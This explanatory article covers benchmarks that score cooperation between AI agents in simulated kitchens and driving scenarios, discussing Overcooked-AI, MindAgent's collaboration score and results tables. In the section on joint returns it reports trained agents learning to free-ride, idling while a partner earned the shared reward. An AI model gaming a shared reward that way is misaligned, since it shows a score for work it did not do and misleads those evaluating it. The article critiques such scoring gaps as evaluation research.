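# Scoring Cooperation Between Language-Model Agents in Cooking and Driving Tasks

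## What is a cooperation benchmark, and why use kitchens and roads?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems under the same conditions. In a cooperation benchmark, two or more agents share a simulated world, and the score usually depends on what they achieve together, such as how many soups they serve before time runs out or how many cars get through a junction without colliding.

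Many of the agents in recent tests are language-model agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly reads a description of the situation and chooses the next action. *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) splits such a program into memory, reasoning and grounding. Memory holds the rules of the game, a description of the current scene and a list of the agent's earlier actions. Reasoning is the language model, which picks an action in plain English. Grounding is ordinary code that turns the English into a legal move and rejects impossible ones. The model may carry nothing over from one decision to the next unless the program supplies it. In *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), a kitchen test, each call to the model starts with no record of earlier calls, so the program includes the player's last six decisions as text.

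### Two cooks and one pot

A single run of the test, called an episode, is a loop. The simulator gives each agent an observation, each agent returns an action, and the simulator works out the actions' combined effect on the world. It then issues a reward, a number that is often zero, and the loop repeats. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop for models that answer in text, adding a function that maps each answer onto an action the game accepts.

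Some light notation helps. Number the agents 1 to $n$. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, a complete description of where everything is. Agent $i$ receives an observation $o_t^i$, which may cover only part of the state, and chooses an action $a_t^i$. The next state depends on $s_t$ and on all the actions together, sometimes with an element of chance. In the simplest team task there is just one reward, $r_t$, and every agent receives it. The joint return is the total over an episode of $T$ steps:

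$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) defines a formal version of this problem. Each agent must act only on the history of its own observations, but the total reward depends on what all the agents do.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game that many later kitchen benchmarks copy. Three onions go into a pot, the soup cooks for 20 steps, and a player puts it on a plate and serves it. Each soup served earns every player 20 points. At each step, a player can move one square in any of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

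Suppose the pot already holds two onions. Cook A is facing it, holding a third onion, and cook B is standing by the plates. A adds the onion while B picks up a plate. The reward is 0 and stays 0 while the soup cooks. B then fills the plate and serves the soup at the hatch, and the reward is 20. If time runs out there, the joint return is 20 for both cooks.

In the same kitchen, B could instead stand in a corner while A puts in the onion, fetches the plate and serves the soup. This may take a few more steps, but the joint return is again 20 if A serves the soup in time.

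Games in which the players share a payoff need their own tests because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, skill at beating an opponent does not carry over to them. In their competitive example, an agent that plans for the worst case picks a branch worth at least 3 and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In their shared-payoff example, the agent picks the branch worth 8, but the human takes the wrong turn and both get 1. A partner's mistake lowers the whole team's payoff, and lowers it further if nobody planned for it.

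### Who gives the orders, and who is the partner?

Two set-ups can look alike on screen but test different things. In one, a central planner sees everything and issues commands to every agent. *MindAgent* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls this planner a dispatcher. With four cooks, one language model writes four commands per step. The paper describes this as a single-agent problem in which nothing is hidden. It can still be hard, because the combinations multiply. Two cooks with six possible moves each have 36 joint moves, and four cooks have 1,296. But it is a scheduling problem, since no cook has to guess what another is about to do.

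Decentralised agents each choose their own actions based on what they see and are told, so two cooks can reach for the same plate. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a kitchen built around such clashes. Both agents know the full recipe and can reach every station, but only one can use a station at a time, and they cannot send messages. In *CoopReflect*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider decentralised control the only realistic option for traffic, because central control of every car is impractical and unlikely to be widely adopted.

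DuoCook falls between the two. One model controls both players through separate calls, and each call includes a note of what the other player is doing. Jiao and colleagues say this tests coordination under a shared score, but not whether a model can interpret an independent partner's behavior.

Scores also depend on where the partner comes from. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means pairing it with partners that were built or trained separately. Agents that learn together can settle on private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents trained on the card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which no human partner would immediately understand. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses the drop in score from self-play to cross-play as an easy check on zero-shot coordination,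 the ability to work well with a partner never met before. Language-model agents usually haven't trained together in the game, so for them self-play just means pairing two agents of the same kind.

The joint return is an outcome measure, a score computed only from what the team achieved. Carroll and colleagues used it "as a proxy for coordination ability". A process measure is computed from the steps, requests and responses along the way. For instance, *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a request for help moved the task forward, and whether the reply did. Sun and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for treating completion rate as a measure of collaboration even where one agent could have finished the job alone. The drawback of process measures is that someone has to decide beforehand what a good run looks like. Sun and colleagues wrote out the correct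 action sequences for all 30 of their tasks by hand.

### The layer that fetches the onion

Language models in these tests rarely control individual movements. Overcooked-AI accepts moves of one square, but the model in Agashe and colleagues' agent writes something like "pick up onion from o0", where o0 is a label for an onion dispenser, and ordinary code turns that into moves. Nearly every benchmark has a similar layer of ready-made skills between the model and the simulator. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a typical one for a cooking game, in which the agent chooses "get lettuce" or "chop" and A*, a standard route-finding method, produces the individual steps.

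Driving tasks use the same arrangement. The language models in Cui and colleagues' simulator choose among commands such as go, stop, slow down and change to the left lane. A route planner and a feedback controller convert each command into throttle, brake and steering for the next half second. In *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the vehicles negotiate in words, and a separate neural network translates the agreed intention into points on the road for the car to follow.

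This skill layer determines how much coordination is left to the agents. If two cooks in a narrow kitchen each choose their own squares, they have to coordinate to get past each other. If a route planner chooses the squares, much of that problem moves into code that isn't being tested. MindAgent's kitchen removes the problem entirely, because every agent can reach every location at any time. A weak skill layer can also make a good model perform worse. *ProAgent* (2023), which describes a language-model agent for Overcooked-AI, relies on the path search that comes with the game and acknowledges that a better controller "can definitely reach better performance".

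DuoCook also pauses its simulation while the model chooses its next move, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. Such a pause would be unrealistic on a road. Cui and colleagues report that large models took about 10 seconds per decision in a driving task that needs a new command every half second, and they trained a smaller model to answer in under 500 milliseconds.

### Why kitchens

Cooking forces people to depend on one another in ways that are easy to see and count. In DuoCook, chopping occupies a player until it is done, while soup boils unattended, so a good team starts the soup and then chops. A player who watches the pot instead breaks no rule but wastes the team's time. Cooks also compete for tools, and one who is chopping exactly the right ingredient can still block the board that a more urgent order needs. If a counter separates the onions from the stove, with one cook on each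 side, neither can finish a dish alone, so they have to hand items over. This is the simplest form of forced collaboration. A designer can strengthen or weaken each of these pressures by moving a few pieces of furniture.

Kitchen benchmarks also leave out a good deal. In the original Overcooked-AI, both cooks see everything, and Gessler and colleagues point out that agents with no private information may not need to communicate. They also note that if the starting position is fixed and nothing happens by chance, the cooks can get a perfect score by following a memorised list of moves, without looking at each other. Their own version of the game therefore adds hidden recipes and randomness. Cooks in these games also have exactly the same goal, and a mistake wastes only a few seconds or a dish.

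Low scores also need careful interpretation. The best model in the DuoCook tests, gpt-6-astra, completed 35% of orders, compared with 21.3% for a scripted player that had the location of every station. The models had to find the stations mostly from a picture, so the 35% score reflects how well the model reads the picture and schedules tasks, as well as any coordination between the two players.

### Why roads

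In driving, unlike in the basic kitchen, one agent can see things that another cannot. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 400 publications, gives this as a main reason for cars to share information, because a vehicle that reasons only from its own viewpoint can miss a hidden hazard and react too late. Simulators have modeled this problem for some years. In *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), for example, each driver sees only what other objects don't block. In some of Cui and colleagues' scenarios, a stationary truck has no destination and earns no reward of its own. It can contribute only by telling the other vehicles something that helps them.

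Driving tasks are also useful because the cars' routes conflict. Liu and colleagues' InterDrive benchmark sends between two and eight cars along largely overlapping paths through junctions, merges and lane changes. The cars cannot get through by caution alone. Liu and colleagues describe two cars, each run by an earlier language-model driver, that stopped close together and stayed there, each yielding to the other. Cui and colleagues accordingly count stagnation as a failure, along with collision. Agents in a kitchen can also block each other in narrow corridors, but at a junction, deciding whether to go or wait is most of the task.

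Each car also has its own destination, so the joint return is usually a sum of individual results, and what suits one driver may not suit the others. This makes driving closer to ordinary life than cooking tasks in which every agent shares the goal of making soup.

Testing any of this requires traffic that reacts to the car. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts closed-loop tests, in which the car drives through a simulation and its actions affect what happens next, with the more common open-loop tests, which compare a predicted path with a recording. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car brakes in time after a warning about a pedestrian it hasn't seen.

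Driving benchmarks have different gaps. Cars at a junction have little to build together, so they rarely need to divide labour and cooperate mostly by warning others and taking turns. Cui and colleagues replace the cameras with a program that describes the scene in words, so the test doesn't measure perception, and the surrounding traffic follows a script. More seriously, Hu and colleagues find that the evidence across the field comes mainly from simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests, and that coordination by large pretrained models has no verifiable real-time safety guarantee in open traffic. A good score at a simulated junction is therefore not enough to justify letting the system drive.

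In both settings, a team can score points while one member stands idle, as Cook B does. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Who is Helping Whom?* They paired human players with agents trained by trial and error (not language models) and counted how often one player's action usefully set up the other's. The correlation between that count and the reward was 0.81 in a kitchen where neither player could finish alone, but 0.19 where one player could do the whole job. A high score therefore may not show how much a team cooperated.

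## How does Overcooked-AI score two cooks?

Overcooked-AI takes place on a small grid. Two cooks stand on floor squares surrounded by counters, pots, a serving hatch, and dispensers with unlimited onions and dishes. Both cooks act simultaneously at each step, and each can carry one object at a time. A cook can interact with the square in front to take an onion from a dispenser, drop it into a pot, or leave it on a counter for the other cook. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes two further rules: neither cook moves if both try to step onto the same square, and a pot starts cooking automatically once it holds three onions.

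Carroll and colleagues ran their test episodes for 400 steps and counted only the soups served, at 20 points each. Suppose two cooks serve 11 soups. The reward is 20 each time a soup goes through the hatch and 0 otherwise, so

$$G = 11 \times 20 = 220$$

Both cooks score 220. A twelfth soup that is still boiling at step 400 adds no points. An average over many episodes need not be a multiple of 20, so an average of 198.8 means slightly fewer than ten soups per episode. In a kitchen with one pot, each soup occupies the pot for 20 steps, and the cooks need time to fill and empty it, so even perfect cooks make fewer than 20 soups and score below 400 points.

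### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues built five layouts, each with its own coordination problem. Cramped Room is a small room with one pot, where the cooks easily bump into each other. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks have to travel between opposite corners, and they meet head-on if they go in opposite directions.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate areas. Each can make soup alone, as *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) points out, but one is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver. A good pair notices this and divides the work accordingly.

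Forced Coordination also separates the cooks, but neither can serve a soup alone. One has to pass onions and dishes over a counter to the other, who has the pots. The cooks can't collide, so the whole problem is getting the right object to the right person in time. Counter Circuit is a loop around a long central table. Either cook can do the whole job by walking around it, but passing onions across the table is quicker, and players don't always notice this.

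*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still reports results separately for each of the same five kitchen layouts.

### Training with copies, testing with people

The 2019 experiment tested whether agents that learn by playing with other AI agents can then cook with humans. Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of agent this way, both by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that lead to reward. The self-play agents practiced with copies of themselves. The population-based agents came from groups of three that trained in every pairing, after which the researchers replaced the worst of the three with a copy of the best that had slightly altered training settings. Agents rarely serve a soup by luck, so the researchers also gave small rewards early in training for useful steps such as putting an onion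 in the pot, and reduced these rewards to zero as training went on.

The researchers also needed human-like partners. For each layout, they recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained a model on each set to predict what a person would do in a given situation. One model was available during the agents' training. The other was kept for the test, where it stood in for a person as a "human proxy". The imitation models sometimes got stuck, for instance by walking into each other over and over, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same position.

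This gave two more agents to compare. One was the first imitation model, unchanged. The other, called the human-aware agent below, trained by reinforcement learning with that imitation model as its partner. Carroll and colleagues paired every agent with the proxy and averaged the return over 100 episodes, repeating the training with five random seeds.

They drew the results as bar charts. Agashe, Fan and Wang (2023) printed averages for agents of the same kinds in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Coordination Abilities in Large Language Models*, the first version of *LLM-Coordination*, and in their later revision of it. Where two figures appear, each is for one of the agent's two possible starting positions.

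| Layout | Self-play agent with its copy | Imitation agent with proxy | Human-aware agent with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 198.8 | 103.5 / 110.0 | 156.4 / 163.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 167.2 | 136.5 / 137.5 | 72.6 / 178.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 59.0 / 70.0 | 126.4 / 129.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 151.9 | 20.5 / 31.0 | 58.9 / 76.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 122.3 | 38.0 / 44.0 | 69.5 / 57.6 |

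When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population-based agents struggled even to match the imitation agent. The imitation agent averaged a little over 100 in Cramped Room, so a self-play agent that earned 198.8 with a copy of itself probably lost around 90 points, nearly half its reward, when it played with the human-like proxy instead.

Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the proxy is a worse cook than a trained agent. To measure how much, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself. This agent also scored below the self-play pairs, but well above the self-play agents when they were partnered with the proxy. The rest of the loss came from the self-play agents' habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the human filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually expected players to move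 in one particular direction for a given task, and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way.

A planning program had the same trouble. It worked out a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, carried out its own first action, looked at what the partner had done and then planned again. The calculation was slow enough that Carroll and colleagues could run it on only two layouts. With its copy, the planner beat the self-play agents. With the proxy its score collapsed, largely because it expected its partner to move efficiently. Giving the planner an exact model of the proxy improved its score. Giving it the other imitation model, which was similar but not identical, could be much worse, because the two cooks got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the episode. (Both cooks always took their single most likely action in this experiment, so nothing random could break the loop.)

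The human-aware agent may have done better simply because its training partner, an imitation model, was erratic and exposed it to more situations, whether or not the model resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also have made agents more robust but didn't help much, and the planner did badly even though it can handle any situation. They accepted, however, that training across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost reward.

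For the last test, the researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both rivals in three layouts and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Across all five, its lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). This analysis excluded 41 games in which people had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06).

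The effect was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people, unlike the proxy, can adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents kept taking the same route to the hatch even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to stay out of the way.

### One total for two cooks

The joint return doesn't separate the two cooks' contributions, so a strong or patient cook can make up for a poor one. For example, when a person learns to step aside, the agent's score goes up even though the agent hasn't learned anything.

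This happened in 2019, when Carroll and colleagues trained agents with a competent human model from the start. On most layouts, the agents never learned to play well and let the model earn the reward alone. The exception was Forced Coordination, where an agent that does nothing earns nothing. On the other layouts, the researchers avoided the problem by starting the agents in self-play and introducing the human model gradually.

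The problem remained in one of the final results. In Asymmetric Advantages, the human-aware agent, paired with the same proxy, averaged 72.6 from one starting position and 178.8 from the other. Carroll and colleagues say that training went badly for the first position and that the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. From the second, the team outscored two self-play agents working together, which the researchers take to mean that the human's role in that arrangement was hard to learn through reinforcement learning.

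The 2019 paper has no solo baseline for its agents, but it does give a rough one for people. When cleaning their recordings, Carroll and colleagues discarded games in which two people together scored less than about what one person could have scored alone. The cut-offs were 220 points in Cramped Room and 180 in Counter Circuit for games of about 1,200 steps, which is about 73 and 60 points per 400 steps. In Counter Circuit, the imitation agent and the proxy together averaged 38 or 44, so two simulated humans did worse than one real person. Even the human-aware agent with the proxy only roughly equalled the solo figure. The proxy is a poor substitute for a human in that kitchen, and a score achieved with it is weak evidence of how well an agent would work with a person.

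The recordings may also be flawed. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) suggests that the game ran too fast for the recorded players to react properly. If so, the proxy has learned to imitate people who were struggling to keep up.

Forced Coordination makes free riding impossible, so a positive return there proves that both cooks did something useful. The return doesn't identify which cook held the team back, because the slower cook sets the pace for both. Since the cooks can't collide, a pair could do well there and still do very badly in a corridor.

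Where help is optional, teams can get the same score with very different amounts of help. In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, two kinds of trained agent, COLE and HSP, each scored 120 in Counter Circuit when paired with a copy of itself, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 useful handovers and the HSP pair 1.82. When a human partner set up a handover in Counter Circuit, the four kinds of agent tested failed to take it up 70% to 98% of the time. In Forced Coordination, the failure rate fell to 37% to 41%.

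An average return can also hide failures in rare situations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) looks for these failures with unit tests, an idea borrowed from software engineering. Each test places an agent in a situation where the right behavior is obvious and checks whether the agent does it. None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests.

### GPT-4 in the kitchen

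In 2023, Agashe and colleagues tested language models in the same five layouts. They first gave four models a written test of 18 hand-picked situations from Overcooked-AI and two chase games they designed. The models had to predict the partner's next action and choose the best response. GPT-4 came close to human performance. GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of the open model Vicuna did much worse, so only GPT-4 played full 400-step games.

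Instead of the grid, GPT-4 received a description generated by ordinary code. It gave the number of steps to each pot and dispenser, whether the partner was blocking the way, what both cooks were holding, and the possible actions. The prompt printed with the revised version also contains the line "We have agreed to follow the following conventions". Two copies of the model could therefore start with some agreed habits. Self-play agents have to learn such habits in training, and the human proxy has no information about them.

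| Layout | Two population-based agents | Two GPT-4 agents | GPT-4-turbo with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 216.9 | 220 | 160 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 190.1 | 280 | 180 / 200 |
| Coordination Ring | 173.8 | 180 | 160 / 140 |
| Forced Coordination | 169.5 | 200 | 120 / 80 |
| Counter Circuit | 140.1 | 160 | 140 / 100 |

Two GPT-4 agents with no training in the game beat both kinds of trained pair in four layouts. They lost only in Coordination Ring, where the self-play pair averaged 190.8. The GPT-4 scores have no spread because the model always made the same choice given the same situation and history.

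The last column comes from the revised version, which used GPT-4-turbo. Scores with the proxy are lower in every layout, but the model also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the proxy alone. GPT-4-turbo still beat the imitation agent and, in nearly every case, the human-aware agent. Because of the cost, it played only one episode from each starting position. The difference between 160 and 140 is one soup, and another run might well have reversed it.

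HSP, a stronger trained agent, did better than GPT-4-turbo in one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, scoring 300.3 and 217.1 against GPT-4-turbo's 180 and 200. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduced HSP, which learns to work with partners who have preferences, such as a dislike of onions.

None of the five original layouts requires a cook to drop its own work to rescue a partner, so Agashe and colleagues added two that do. In one, gates block the way to the serving area, and only a cook with empty hands can open them. The gates close again soon after opening, and there is no counter to leave the soup on, so a cook carrying soup needs its partner to open the gate. In the other, one cook is locked in with a finished soup. GPT-4 could work out how to help in both layouts and outscored the trained agents, but only after the researchers added a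 "helper directive" to the prompt telling it to watch for a partner in need. Planning a rescue when told to look for one is a more limited ability than noticing the need unprompted.

The revised version includes a test that helps show what the Overcooked-AI score measures. Agashe and colleagues wrote three kinds of multiple-choice questions, which tested understanding the scene, inferring what the partner knows or intends, and choosing the best joint move. GPT-4-turbo answered more than 80% of the first kind correctly, but no model reached 40% on the third. The researchers then compared four models' answers with their game scores. Success in Overcooked-AI correlated strongly with understanding the scene but only moderately with inferring what the partner knows or intends. A correlation across four models is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because both cooks can see everything,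 so a cook that does the next sensible job will usually do well.

The results were very different in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must rely on hints. GPT-4-turbo averaged 13.3 points out of 25, while trained agents averaged about 24. GPT-4-turbo's score fell to 10.3 without a separate step for interpreting its partner's hints. It did cope well with an unfamiliar trained agent, averaging 15.0, while one of the trained agents fell from 23.7 with a copy of itself to 11.3 with that same partner.

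### Later models

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and its scores are mainly of historical interest. They are hard to update because researchers keep changing the environment. In Xu and colleagues' version, an episode lasts 50 steps and soup cooks in five, so its returns can't be compared with a 220 from the original. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the soup with three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, and the cooks have to choose the same salad without talking.

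Studies that keep the original game have tended to use smaller models or to turn the model's reasoning into something that takes less compute to run. *CausalPlan* (2025) tests open models of up to 70 billion parameters on the five layouts and adds a planning method based on cause and effect. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares its agent with CausalPlan and ProAgent but leaves out another language-model cook that can chat with its partner. If that cook had been included, the comparison would have mixed the quality of the agent with the benefit of being able to chat.

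The recent environment most similar to Cramped Room is the open kitchen in *Theory of Scene*, where an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Every method tested there delivered the dish in almost every episode, so the comparison depends on how many dishes each pair delivers before time runs out.

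## What does MindAgent's collaboration score measure?

MindAgent's collaboration score (CoS) is the share of orders completed, averaged over several rates at which orders arrive. Gong and colleagues introduced it in 2023 along with CuisineWorld, a simulated kitchen, and MindAgent, the program that lets a language model run that kitchen. In Overcooked-AI, cooks make the same soup repeatedly and orders never expire. CuisineWorld instead has several dishes due at once, each with its own deadline.

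### Orders that expire

CuisineWorld has 33 dishes, 27 ingredients and eight kinds of cooking tool. Tuna sashimi needs only chopped tuna, while pork pasta needs several tools. The researchers sorted the dishes into 12 levels, three in each of four difficulty classes. They numbered the levels from 0 to 12 but left out level 6, which was pizza. Dishes in the same level share some steps, so preparation for one order can sometimes help with another.

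The game runs in text. At each step, the simulator lists where every agent is, what it is holding, what each tool contains, and which tools and agents are busy. Each agent then gets one of five commands: go to a location, get an item, put down its item, activate a tool, or do nothing. An agent that is chopping ignores commands until it has finished, and no agent can use a blender while it is running.

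New orders join the queue at a fixed interval. Putting the right dish on the serving table completes an order. If nobody serves the dish in time, the order expires and counts as a failure. The time limit depends on how complicated the dish is.

### One model writes all the commands

In most of the experiments, GPT-4 is the dispatcher, or central planner. Its prompt contains the recipes, the rules, hints written by the researchers, and a worked example of a different dish. MindAgent adds the current state of the kitchen and a record of a fixed number of recent steps, because the full history would not fit.

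Ordinary code then extracts the commands from GPT-4's answer by matching text patterns, because the model sometimes surrounds them with its reasoning or with apologies for earlier mistakes. A second piece of code checks whether each command is possible and returns an error message if it isn't. For example, GPT-4 gets the message "agent ids cannot be the same" if it gives the same agent two different jobs.

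The game carries out commands in the order the planner lists them, so if two agents need the same pan, the one listed first uses it first.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Gong and colleagues say they chose a central planner mostly because it needs less prompt text and fewer model calls. With separate models, each agent would need its own copy of the recipes, rules and example, plus a description of what the others were doing. Four agents would also need four model calls at each step instead of one.

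### Working out the score

The researchers run each level at five different order intervals. Let $c_i$ be the number of orders completed at interval $i$, and $f_i$ the number that failed. Then

$$\mathrm{CoS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{c_i}{c_i+f_i}$$

$M$ is the number of intervals, normally five. The fraction is the completion rate at one interval, and the score is the plain average of these rates. It ranges from 0, for a team that serves nothing in time, to 1, for a team that completes every order at every pace. An order still waiting when the episode ends seems to be left out, since it has neither succeeded nor failed. That may be why two teams facing the same pace can have slightly different totals.

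Averaging over several paces rewards teams that keep up longer as orders speed up, which a single test at a comfortable pace can't do. Gong and colleagues argue that when orders are rare, almost any team can complete them, whether or not its members work well together. As orders speed up, a badly organized team should fall behind first, and a well organized one will fail later.

The table gives an example from level 3, which serves salmon and tuna sushi, with GPT-4 directing the agents. The first column is the time between orders, as a multiple of the shortest interval.

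| Gap between orders | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 10 of 26 (0.385) | 16 of 27 (0.593) |
| 1.5 | 10 of 17 (0.588) | 16 of 19 (0.842) |
| 2 | 11 of 13 (0.846) | 15 of 17 (0.882) |
| 2.5 | 12 of 12 (1.000) | 12 of 13 (0.923) |
| 3 (slowest) | 11 of 11 (1.000) | 12 of 12 (1.000) |
| **CoS** | **0.764** | **0.848** |

For two agents, the five completion rates average 0.764. The agents served between 10 and 12 dishes at every pace, and their completion rate rose from 0.385 to 1 because the number of orders fell from 26 to 11.

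Four agents scored higher than two, but they completed only 31% more orders over the five settings (71 versus 54). Dishes per agent fell from 27 to just under 18. This is partly because two agents already completed every order at the two slowest paces, which left almost no room for improvement. At the fastest pace, where two agents left many orders unserved, four made 60% more dishes.

CoS also weights each pace equally, even though the fastest has more than twice as many orders as the slowest. If the score were total completed orders divided by total orders, it would be 0.68 for two agents and 0.81 for four.

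Gong and colleagues report two different scores for GPT-4 with two agents on level 3, 0.764 in the main tables and 0.686 in a separate table comparing GPT-4 with other models. The counts differ at two of the middle paces, where the separate table has 11 of 18 and 11 of 13 and the main tables have 11 of 13 and 12 of 12. The figures for three and four agents match. Both scores remain in the 2024 version, with no explanation of the difference. Going from two agents to four adds 0.084 if the two-agent score is 0.764, but 0.162, nearly twice as much, if it is 0.686.

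### Two, three and four agents

Gong and colleagues conclude in the 2023 paper that "more agents will lead to better collaboration efficiencies". The Level 3 results fit that claim, but Level 3 is one of the levels most favorable to it. In the 2024 version, they say they used Level 3 for their follow-up tests because performance there clearly improved with more agents. The averages over all 12 levels look different from the Level 3 results. The last row below is the sum of completed orders in the full tables.

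| Gap between orders | Two agents | Three agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fastest) | 0.318 | 0.368 | 0.349 |
| 1.5 | 0.486 | 0.549 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.791 | 0.785 |
| 2.5 | 0.912 | 0.846 | 0.875 |
| 3 (slowest) | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.859 |
| **Average CoS** | **0.673** | **0.694** | **0.692** |
| Orders completed | 628 | 667 | 690 |

Adding a third agent raises the average collaboration score by 0.021. Adding a fourth lowers the average by 0.002 and reduces the score on nine of the 12 levels. Four agents complete about 10% more orders than two. Each result comes from three episodes and the tables give no measure of spread, so differences this small could be due to chance.

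Three or four agents do better than two at the three faster paces but worse at the slower ones. At level 0, which serves only salmon meatcake, two agents completed all 18 orders at the slowest pace, while four completed 14 of 18. The researchers concluded that the planner struggles with a larger team when there is less to do. CoS hides this pattern because it averages the gains at faster paces with the losses at slower ones.

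The 2024 version makes a weaker claim than the original, that a third agent generally helps but adding more may lower performance because larger teams are harder to coordinate. The tables fit this claim better than the original one, although adding a third agent still lowers the score on three levels, including a drop from 0.687 to 0.528 on level 2.

### What the planner has to solve

Gong and colleagues treat the game as a single-agent problem, and they write it out as one of allocation. Let $v_{pim}$ be 1 if agent $i$ gets subtask $m$ of order $p$, and 0 otherwise, and let $u_{pim}$ be the value of that assignment minus its cost. The planner should choose the assignments that give

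$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{p}\sum_{i}\sum_{m} u_{pim}\,v_{pim}$$

At most one agent can take each subtask, and the work must fit within the time available. GPT-4 never receives these values, so it has to estimate them from the recipes and messages such as "collect finish".

MindAgent's collaboration score (CoS) measures how well one planner schedules work under load, a hard problem that people who run factories or delivery fleets face versions of every day. The formula has no term for what one agent knows about another or expects it to do. If two agents fetch the same piece of salmon, it is because the planner sent them both. If one machine with four independent arms replaced the four agents, the planner would receive the same information, write the same four commands and get the same CoS.

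The common failures fit this description. In replays, Gong and colleagues saw GPT-4 overlook the order at the front of the queue until it expired. GPT-4 also had trouble assigning agents to the right jobs when several dishes were in progress. It also misread the rules. It would activate a tool, try to remove the food immediately, fail, and then send the agent to do something else when it should have waited.

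The score depends on the program as well as on scheduling skill. The researchers tested GPT-4 on level 3 with two agents, removing or shortening parts of the program one at a time. CoS fell from 0.764 to 0.714 without the hints, to 0.710 with the worked example cut to two steps, and to 0.311 without the feedback messages. In that last case, the team completed 18 orders over the five paces, compared with 54 with the full program, and the replays showed GPT-4 repeating mistakes and getting stuck for long periods.

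The model and the agents were the same in all these tests. Removing the simulator's messages lowered the score by more than 0.45 points, while changing the team size moved the average by no more than about 0.02. A high CoS therefore reflects the whole program, including the ordinary code that reports mistakes. A planner that can recover when told that a command failed may score much higher than one that has to notice the failure itself.

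The number of agents in the prompt's worked example made little difference to teams of four, which scored 0.851 with a two-agent example and 0.848 with a four-agent one. Gong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have split the four agents into two independent pairs. If so, the team succeeded partly by avoiding coordination among all four. Three agents, which can't split evenly into pairs, scored 0.775 with the two-agent example and 0.822 with a three-agent one.

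Other models did much worse on the same level. Claude-2 scored 0.313 with two agents and 0.473 with four, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 0. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt to suit GPT-4 and Claude. Adapting it for the others made little difference.

### The choice of pace

Claude-2's results show how much the score depends on the chosen intervals. With two agents, it completed three orders at each of the four faster paces and four at the slowest. Its completion rate rose from 0.125 to 0.667, mainly because the number of orders fell from 24 to 6. If the researchers had tested it only at slow paces, it would have looked fairly competent.

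Even with the same GPT-4 and the same formula, the choice of intervals can change which team scores higher. Four agents average more than two over the three faster paces (0.575 versus 0.504) but less over the two slower paces (0.867 versus 0.925).

A comparison with a trained planner has a similar weakness. Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program that controlled two agents, with carefully designed rewards for useful steps. It scored 0.451 on level 1 and 0.598 on level 4, compared with 0.947 and 0.917 for GPT-4. Those GPT-4 scores come from the second-slowest pace alone, and its averages over all five paces are 0.706 and 0.664.

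To set the intervals between orders, the researchers first estimated how long one agent would need to make the dish. They worked out the best sequence of steps, allowed three actions for each connection between steps (go, get and put), and added the time spent waiting for tools. They then multiplied the total by 0.3 and by a number from 1 for the fastest pace to 3 for the slowest. At the slowest pace, the interval is therefore 0.9 times the estimated time.

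This gives a rough idea of what a lone cook might score, which the main tables don't report. A cook who took exactly the estimated time and never wasted work on an order that expired could complete about 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the orders at the five paces, for an average CoS of 0.60. Two agents directed by GPT-4 averaged 0.673.

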